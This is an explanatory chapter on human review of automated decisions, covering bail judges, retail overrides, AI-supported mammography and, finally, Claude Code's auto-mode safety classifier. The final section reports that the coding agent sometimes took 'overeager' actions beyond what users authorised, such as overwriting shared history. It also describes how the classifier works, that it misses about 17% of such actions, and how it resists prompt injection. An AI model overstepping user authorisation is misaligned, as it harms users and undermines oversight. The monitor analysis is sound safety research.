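Remote assistance can replace a safety driver only if the software handles emergencies well enough without one. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. If that figure holds up, its cars are safer with no one watching than ordinary cars are with a driver. Uber's software in 2018 fell far short of that standard, and a remote assistant would not have made it safer because the software would not have contacted one in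 time.

When errors develop slowly enough for a remote assistant to respond, whether assistants catch as many as a constant watcher depends on the share of errors for which the software requests help. If assistants give the right answer 95% of the time, requests covering 35% of errors would match a complacent watcher who catches 33%, as in Parasuraman's experiment. Matching a watcher who catches 82% would require requests for 86% of errors. Even 35% coverage could be attractive, because answering requests takes a small fraction of the staff time that constant watching does.

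The companies have not published the share of their cars' errors that lead to a request for help, and they cannot learn it from their audits of assistants. Tesla, for instance, audits a random sample of help requests to see whether its assistants acted correctly. That sample contains no trips on which a car made a mistake without asking for help. To find those, a company would have to review trips on which nothing seemed to go wrong.

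Outsiders sometimes do this checking instead. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses before the company recalled its software in December 2025. Nobody has said publicly whether those cars requested remote assistance. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph any vehicle passing its extended stop arms, so they would have recorded the violation even without a request from the car.

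## Bail and retail ordering: the harm from overriding too often

The remote assistant in Austin turned a correct decision into a dangerous one. Researchers have measured how often reviewers do this in two settings where people routinely override software. At a chain of car-parts stores, merchants could overrule a tool that decided which products to drop. In an American city, judges could overrule a formula that recommended whom to release before trial. Both groups' overrides made results worse on average, although some helped.

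### Merchants who kept what the software would have dropped

The retailer's software flagged products that no longer seemed worth stocking in particular stores, and merchants who disagreed could keep them on the shelves. The retailer tested whether this discretion helped by running an experiment on more than 4,000 flagged products across 2,815 stores. For each product, it followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%.

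Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides lost money on products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, but made money on products whose sales were still growing.

The evidence is stronger for the difference between old and new products than for the overall loss. In most of the study's robustness checks, the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level, while the gain on growing products was significant at the 1% level in all. The gain on a growing product was typically two to four times the loss on an older one, so growing products must have been a small minority of those flagged.

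A plausible explanation is that the software had little sales history for a new part, while a merchant might know that the cars it fits are reaching the age when it wears out. For a part that had sold steadily for years, the sales record probably contained most of what the merchant knew.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A formula scored each defendant's risk from factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%.

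The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. These rates imply that harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common.

A judge who detains more people than the formula recommends will probably see less misconduct, but that does not make the judge better at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the formula had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

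Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers fitted a line relating each judge's release rate to the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For the defendants the formula recommended releasing, just over 80% of the total, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%.

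Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and they report the same figure in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This claim is much less secure than the comparison with the formula, which is more precise and gives similar results for different types of misconduct and different groups of defendants. Misconduct was 15.9% among the people the judges released, and the researchers estimate it would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges were detaining the safer people. But the 14.7% has a standard error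 of one percentage point, nearly as large as the gap between the two figures.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the formula. Luck does not seem to explain this, because a judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict those in the second half.

The estimates were too noisy to rate individual judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were very likely to be worse than the formula and everyone else. The two groups overrode the formula about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not distinguish the groups either. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

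Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), by contrast, found that hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Counting overrides would have helped a supervisor assess those managers, but not decide which judges to trust.

The judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the formula left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release.

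Weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges' rate barely changed.

### Why people override too much

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the person who would replace it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015 after a series of forecasting experiments. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive people more easily than algorithms for similar mistakes.

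The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Employers could therefore allow only small adjustments, which would limit the damage from overrides without removing people's sense of control.

Fear of blame can also distort decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, people may blame the judge, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Reviewers of other systems face a similar imbalance when letting an error through looks negligent and a mistaken override goes unnoticed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. The recommendation may have given judges some protection from blame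 if the decision turned out badly.

But fear of blame can also reduce overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Whether fear of blame increases or reduces overrides depends on which mistake the public will notice.

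Wanting to look diligent probably also leads reviewers to override too often, although none of these studies isolates this motive. Reviewers may feel that they look idle if they never change the software's decisions. An employer who treats the number of changes as a sign of effort would make this worse.

### What close supervision does to people

Economists have studied the costs of interference mainly in relationships between managers and employees. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* explains why a manager might gain by staying out of a subordinate's work. Both can investigate possible projects. The manager makes the choice after learning enough to do so, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal. The more often the manager investigates, the less likely the subordinate's research is to matter, so the subordinate does less of it.

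In a simple version, suppose the subordinate gains 1 from getting a proposal adopted, and finding a good project with probability *e* costs the subordinate *e*²/2 in effort. If the manager finds a project with probability *E*, the subordinate's best choice is

*e* = 1 − *E*

When the manager does no research, the subordinate always finds a project. When the manager's research succeeds half the time, the subordinate's success rate also drops to half, and together they find a project only 75% of the time. The manager's extra effort leaves the firm with fewer projects, although the manager may prefer the ones it has. Aghion and Tirole point out that an overloaded manager interferes less, which encourages subordinates to take more initiative. Simon's account of scarce attention did not include this advantage.

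Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a more psychological effect in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the employee, had 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the employer, who received two points for each point given. Before the employee chose, the employer could set a minimum contribution or leave the choice free.

Employees gave 17.5 points on average when the employer imposed a minimum of 10, and 23 when the employer left them free. With a minimum of 5, the averages were about 12 and 25. Many employees apparently took the minimum as a sign of distrust. But a high enough minimum increased what they gave. When the minimum was 20, employees gave about 25 points if the employer imposed it and 17 if the employer didn't.

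The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the two weaker versions of the experiment four times, with 476 participants, and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were mostly small.

### Which costs apply to software

A scoring formula has no motivation to lose, so it processes the next case the same way however often a reviewer overrides it. Aghion and Tirole's argument and Falk and Kosfeld's result therefore do not apply to such software.

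Frequent overrides and close supervision can discourage the people who build and run an automated system. A team has less reason to improve a forecasting tool if merchants will ignore its forecasts, and engineers may resent needing approval for every routine change. These effects depend on how people experience the supervision, so a supervisor could reduce them by explaining the checks or letting the team help design the checks.

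Close supervision has two other drawbacks that apply fully to software. A decision that waits for approval may come too late to be useful, and supervisors may overturn good decisions, a loss that the break-even rule includes as *f·M*.

Overrides can also make it impossible to tell whether the software was right. Once a judge detains someone the software recommended releasing, nobody can find out how that person would have behaved if released. If developers then retrain the software on the final decisions, it may learn to copy the reviewers' mistakes. The car-parts retailer avoided this problem by ignoring its merchants' overrides in a random 15% of stores, which showed what would have happened without them. A bank could do the same with a small share of its reviewers' overrides, as long as it could afford the errors it let through.

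### When an override pays

A reviewer who has read a file has already used the attention it required, so whether to override depends on how likely the decision is to be wrong. In the bank example, correcting a wrong decision saves $500 and overturning a right one costs $300. Overriding therefore saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 300/(500 + 300), or 37.5%.

The software's decision on an average file has only a 1% chance of being wrong. By Bayes' rule, to raise that to 37.5%, the reviewer needs a clue about 59 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. If the software improves and the error rate falls to 0.5%, the clue has to be about 119 times as common. A vague feeling that an applicant looks risky will rarely be that informative.

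Overrides help when the reviewer has information the system lacks. Reconsidering a fact that the system already weights correctly adds nothing. A reviewer could also help by interpreting the same facts better than a crude formula does, but the bail data suggest this would gain little. A much more sophisticated algorithm using the same facts reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points.

Sometimes a person needs only common sense to spot an algorithm's error. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each.

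Extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell whether it matters. The weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones but used them badly. Research by Balakrishnan and colleagues suggests this is hard because people tend to blend their own judgement with the algorithm's. As a result, they give the algorithm too much weight when they have important extra information and too little when they don't.

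The best evidence for human judgement comes from a setting where reviewers had time to learn about each case. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flagged students at risk of dropping out. The advisers, not the software, decided what to do for each student, such as correcting a class schedule or suggesting career counselling.

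The researchers looked for interventions that were related to students' later results even after accounting for all the information an algorithm could have used. They estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were of kinds that passed this test. The advisers' notes often mentioned money troubles or personal circumstances. Passing is necessary to show expertise but does not prove it, because the intervention might have changed the results even if the adviser had chosen students arbitrarily.

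These advisers held 5,269 meetings with 520 students, or about ten per student. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The judges may have had little opportunity to learn anything new, which would help explain why few of them improved on the formula.

### Filtering and rationing overrides

A company can allow some overrides and ban others. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four authors. Algorithms set Zalando's discounts separately for each country. Managers could offer a bigger discount, but it had to be the same in every country.

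Before the first experiment, Zalando ranked the managers' proposed discounts by how their predicted profit margin compared with the algorithm's. For 15 days, it blocked a random selection from the bottom half of the ranking. Revenue from those products fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because the products would otherwise have made almost no profit.

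The second experiment covered the whole range and blocked overrides regardless of their ranking. Among products whose prices managers had tried to change, blocking the overrides reduced revenue by 38% and had no statistically significant effect on profit overall. However, blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit. These results suggest that Zalando would do best to block only the worst-ranked overrides.

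The experiments lasted only about two weeks, so they could not show whether higher prices left more unsold stock at the end of the season. The filter relies on the company's own forecasts, so if a manager proposes a discount because of a trend the forecasts miss, it may look like a mistake. The filter could then block some of the overrides that contain the most new information.

Another option is to ration overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can override a default policy only a limited number of times. The caseworker should use an override only if the gain is at least the expected value of saving it for later. Suppose two cases remain and the caseworker has one override left. If overrides help in half of all cases, with an average gain of $100 when they do, saving the override is worth $50 on average, so the caseworker should use it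 on the first case only if the gain is at least $50.

How often the caseworker should override depends on how the possible gains vary. If a few cases offer enormous gains, the caseworker should save overrides for them, but there is less reason to wait if the gains are all fairly similar. Making every gain ten times as large does not change how often to override, because the value of waiting also rises tenfold.

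In records from a homelessness service in St. Louis, overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Caseworkers who expected similar gains from most cases might behave this way, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern. The model also assumes that the caseworker can tell how much each override would help. Most of the bail judges apparently could not, so limiting their overrides would have reduced the number of bad ones without helping them choose better ones.

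## Breast screening: directing human readers to the riskier cases

Zalando and the homelessness service limited what reviewers could change. Many breast screening programmes are short of radiologists, which gives them a reason to limit how much reading reviewers do. A large Swedish trial tested one way to do this. Software estimated the risk in each scan, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists.

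### Two readers for every scan

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. A consensus meeting can settle difficult cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes the work as repetitive because a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

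In double reading, two radiologists read every scan, regardless of its risk. Radiologists in the Swedish trial who worked this way found about five cancers per 1,000 women. The second reader therefore read about 200 scans for each cancer found, and the first reader had probably already noticed most of those cancers.

### What the Swedish trial changed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a random number generator assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did, and rolled a die before each session to choose which group's scans to read.

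In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

| Score | Radiologists | What the software showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Riskiest 1% or so | Two | The same, plus a warning flag |

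Readers could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after their own reading. They were also supposed to recall every woman whose scan had a warning flag, unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. The software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. About 7% of scans scored 10.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
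| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, that would save about 970 hours. Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false positives hardly changed. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so finding more of them is not always a benefit, although none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

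Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years. They are the trial's main measure of what the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. (The counts in the table come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.) The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that goal.

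The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* and other news reports emphasised that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = 0.41). The trial does establish that radiologists could do just over half the readings without a large increase in interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the higher detection rate does not mean a matching fall in missed cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists may have found some of them one round early, which could spare women harsher treatment,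 and others may be harmless. The next screening round should help to distinguish the two, because early detection now would leave fewer cancers to find then. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study that round.

### Where the additional cancers came from

No scan in the AI group was supposed to get more than the two readers that every control scan had. Scans that scored 10 had two, and nearly all the others had one. Reallocating readers therefore explains the reduced workload but cannot by itself explain why more cancers were found.

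The marks are one possible cause, since they work somewhat like another reader. The score may also have helped. Hernström and colleagues showed it to readers because they expected that people who knew how common cancer was in a batch would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This fits the luggage experiments in the chapter on recruiters, where volunteers missed far fewer tools when tools were common. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans that scored 10, but in only one in 5,000 that scored 7 or less. MASAI introduced the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

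The readers recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the software had marked with a warning flag, which helped to keep false positives down.

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, gives more direct evidence that additional checks on high-risk cases are useful. Researchers randomly offered MRI scans to some of the women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). Those who had the MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower, according to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. The trial did not give MRI scans to women with low scores, so it does not measure how much better choosing women by AI score is than choosing them at random.

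### Chow's rule for when to ask a person

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when software should pass a case to someone else instead of answering. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and passing the case on carries a penalty of *c*. If the software's best answer has a chance *e* of being wrong, the average penalty for answering is *e*. The software should answer when *e* is less than *c* and pass the case on when *e* is more.

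For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses this as two thresholds. If *p* is the probability that the answer is yes, the software answers no when *p* is below *c*, answers yes when *p* is above 1 − *c*, and otherwise refers the case to a person. With *c* = 0.2, it answers yes whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. Rough probabilities are therefore enough, as long as they put each case on the right side of each threshold.

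In screening, the two mistakes have different costs. Let *L* be the loss from clearing a woman who has cancer and *M* the loss from recalling a healthy one. The software should ask a radiologist when

min(*p·L*, (1 − *p*)·*M*) > *c*

With *L* = 1,000, *M* = 50 and *c* = 1, it would clear scans with less than a 0.1% chance of cancer, recall women whose chance was above 98%, and send the rest to a person. The lower threshold, *c*/*L*, is the same as Deming's break-even defect rate. MASAI applied the idea more cautiously, because at least one person read every scan and the score only determined whether a second person did too.

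### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that the person is always right (*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, 2023). A newer method, learning to defer, drops that assumption. The software trains on cases that people have also judged, and learns to estimate how likely the person is to be right on each. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give the standard rule, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the software to be right.

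That rule charges nothing for the person's time. Software with a 97% chance of being right would interrupt a radiologist whose chance was 97.1%. Including the attention cost changes the condition to

*e*(software) > *c* + *e*(person)

where each *e* is a chance of error. The table uses invented figures, with *c* equal to a 2% chance of a mistake.

| Scan | Software's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer, with cost |
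|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3% | Ask | Ask |
| B | 10% | 12% | Ask | Don't ask |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | Don't ask | Don't ask |

The two rules disagree about scan B, which is hard for the software but even harder for the radiologist. Sending it to the radiologist would use up a reading and make the answer slightly worse.

The method is most useful when people and software make different mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which examined 95 cancers, found signs of this. The software missed eight, seven of which appeared as a mass. At least one human first reader missed 15, of which only seven were masses and six were lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. But MASAI found fewer lobular cancers with AI support than without it, 31 against 40. Chance could explain that difference too, and the evidence is too weak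 to justify sorting scans by the type of cancer they might contain.

Estimates of a reader's accuracy also go out of date, for instance as the reader tires (see the chapter on coding agents). Mou and colleagues also point out that once the system is running, it can observe the reader's accuracy only on the cases it defers.

### The same readings, more cancers

An invented example shows how much sorting alone could achieve. Suppose 10,000 scans contain 60 cancers, and software puts 1,000 scans in a high-risk group that contains 50 of them. The split was similar among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, where the 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Suppose also that each reading catches 70% of the cancers that earlier readings missed, and that the programme has capacity for 11,000 readings.

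| Policy | Readings | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Read every scan once | 10,000 | 42.0 |
| Add 1,000 second readings, chosen at random | 11,000 | 43.3 |
| Add 1,000 second readings, all high-risk | 11,000 | 52.5 |
| Read every scan twice | 20,000 | 54.6 |

Moving the second readings to high-risk scans catches nine more cancers with the same amount of work. It also gets 96% of the benefit of full double reading with 45% fewer readings. A second reading finds one more cancer per 95 high-risk scans, but only one per 4,300 low-risk scans.

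The example overstates the benefit of a second reading, because a cancer that one radiologist overlooks is likely to be difficult for the next to detect, and some are impossible to detect. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), Swiss radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%.

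### When the score is confidently wrong

This approach depends on the score. When a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan, with no marks from the software and having just learned that the scan is probably healthy. If that radiologist misses the cancer, the programme records the low score as correct, and nobody discovers the error until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

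Such cases are probably common among interval cancers. In Norwegian research on the same version of Transpara, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*, 39% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. MASAI's rule would have given the other 61% a single reader, though many of them may have been invisible at the time. Even when a case scores high, readers may look in the wrong place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, the software located 35% correctly and marked the wrong spot in 24%.

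The low cancer count among mammograms that scored low in MASAI is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only the cancers that a single reader found after seeing a reassuring score. Retraining the software on those results could make it give even lower scores to the kinds of cancer it already misses, much as software trained on judges' decisions can repeat their mistakes.

A programme can guard against this by giving a random sample of low-risk scans the full double reading. The second reader should not see the score. The sample has to be random because picking scans that look suspicious would miss those where the software and the reader are both wrongly confident.

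### How many low-risk scans to audit

Suppose that a fraction *q* of low-risk scans contain a cancer that the first reader missed, and that the second reader catches a share *d* of these. The chance that an audit of *n* scans finds none is (1 − *q·d*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives, for small *q*,

*n* ≈ 3/(*q·d*)

| Missed cancers among low-risk scans | Scans to audit if the second reader catches all | Scans to audit if the second reader catches 70% |
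|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 21,400 |

An audit of 4,300 scans would use about 9% of the readings that MASAI saved, and an audit of 21,400 would use 44%. A programme should therefore first decide what miss rate would make it change its policy. It could use the break-even error rate from the first chapter, which is *c*/(*d·L*) if false alarms are negligible. Substituting this rate into the formula gives *n* = 3*L*/*c*. At *c* per reading, the audit costs 3*L*, the loss avoided by catching three errors, however good the second reader is. The bank in the first chapter, with $2 reviews and $500 errors, would need to audit 750 files at a total cost of $1,500.

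Audits of these sizes can reveal that a problem exists, but they measure it poorly. If an audit of 3,000 scans finds one missed cancer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 120,000 to one in 540, even with a perfect second reader. To detect a doubling of the rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the programme could audit 10,000 scans and raise an alarm if it found 16 or more missed cancers. That would detect the change 84% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the programme could restore double reading for low-risk scans until the problem was fixed, much as Dodge's inspection plan returns to full inspection after a defect.

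An average can also hide poor performance at a single site. If a clinic with a new type of X-ray machine supplies 2% of the low-risk scans, a random audit of 3,000 of them will include only about 60 from that clinic, so the programme should sample it more heavily. MASAI offers little guidance on this because it used one AI system and one type of machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a new trial at 30 sites, which may show more about how performance varies.

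MASAI did not include a random audit of low-risk scans, but its control group can serve as one. Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the software on the control group's scans. If the scores follow the same pattern as in the AI group, about 40,000 of those scans will score 7 or less. Two radiologists read each of them without seeing a score, so any cancers they found in these scans are ones the software would have ranked as low risk. This count will leave out cancers that neither radiologist could see, so the team also needs to count the interval cancers at each score.

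## Coding agents: from approving every command to automated review

Coding agents have moved further from human review than the Swedish screening trial, in which at least one radiologist still read every scan. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs shell commands on a programmer's computer. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a database. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user to approve almost every action that changed something. Since 14 August 2026, the default on several subscription plans has been "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the actions.

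### Why people stopped reading the prompts

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, and someone who read every one might approve just as many, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so without an automated reviewer those sessions would have had no reviewer.

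A user could also avoid approval prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do little damage. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people supervise its agents. Blockchain News gives the main figures. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

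These habits are compatible, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no and has little need to interrupt, while one who lets it run has to watch and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking before each action to checking during the work, which takes less attention when most actions are fine.

The figures do not show whether the interruptions caught real mistakes. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, or may set harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the trend may reflect users changing a setting they never liked.

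Watching an agent also works only while someone is there, and few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

They can usually fix a mistake afterwards. Latent Space reports that only 0.8% of the actions in the study taken through Anthropic's programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for a coding agent, about eight actions in 1,000 could not be undone, and any mistake in them would have to be caught beforehand.

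### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as safer than switching off permission checks but warned that it would still let some risky actions through. The system sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules permit | Goes ahead |
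| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | Goes ahead |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere on the computer | Goes to the classifier |

Edits inside the project skip the classifier because programmers normally keep a history of their files and can undo a bad change. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python program.

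The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Withholding the explanations means the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Withholding the files and pages protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic tested a version that included all of this material, and it was worse at catching unauthorised actions. However, if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the restricted classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

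Each action in the third tier goes through up to two stages:

1. A quick filter answers yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, "Clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

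### What the second stage gains and loses

In March, Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which the agent, while trying to help, went beyond what an employee had authorised.

| Classifier | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
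| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms and adds about 104 misses per million actions. It is therefore worth using unless a miss does more than roughly 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, which may take a few seconds and cost a few cents. Deleting a company's customer records would do far more than 780 times that much harm.

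The limit of 20 blocks per session helps explain Anthropic's choice. False alarms would use up that limit in about 235 actions with the quick filter alone, or about 5,000 with both stages, and the program would then go back to interrupting the user. A company could reasonably accept the more frequent interruptions only on its production servers.

The 17% is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52. The true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of those changes.

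Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Its next study tested how carefully people review actions.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the researchers were measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The classifier judged them too.

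The testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining entries in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier raises the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, just as a cancer that one radiologist misses is often hard for the next to spot.

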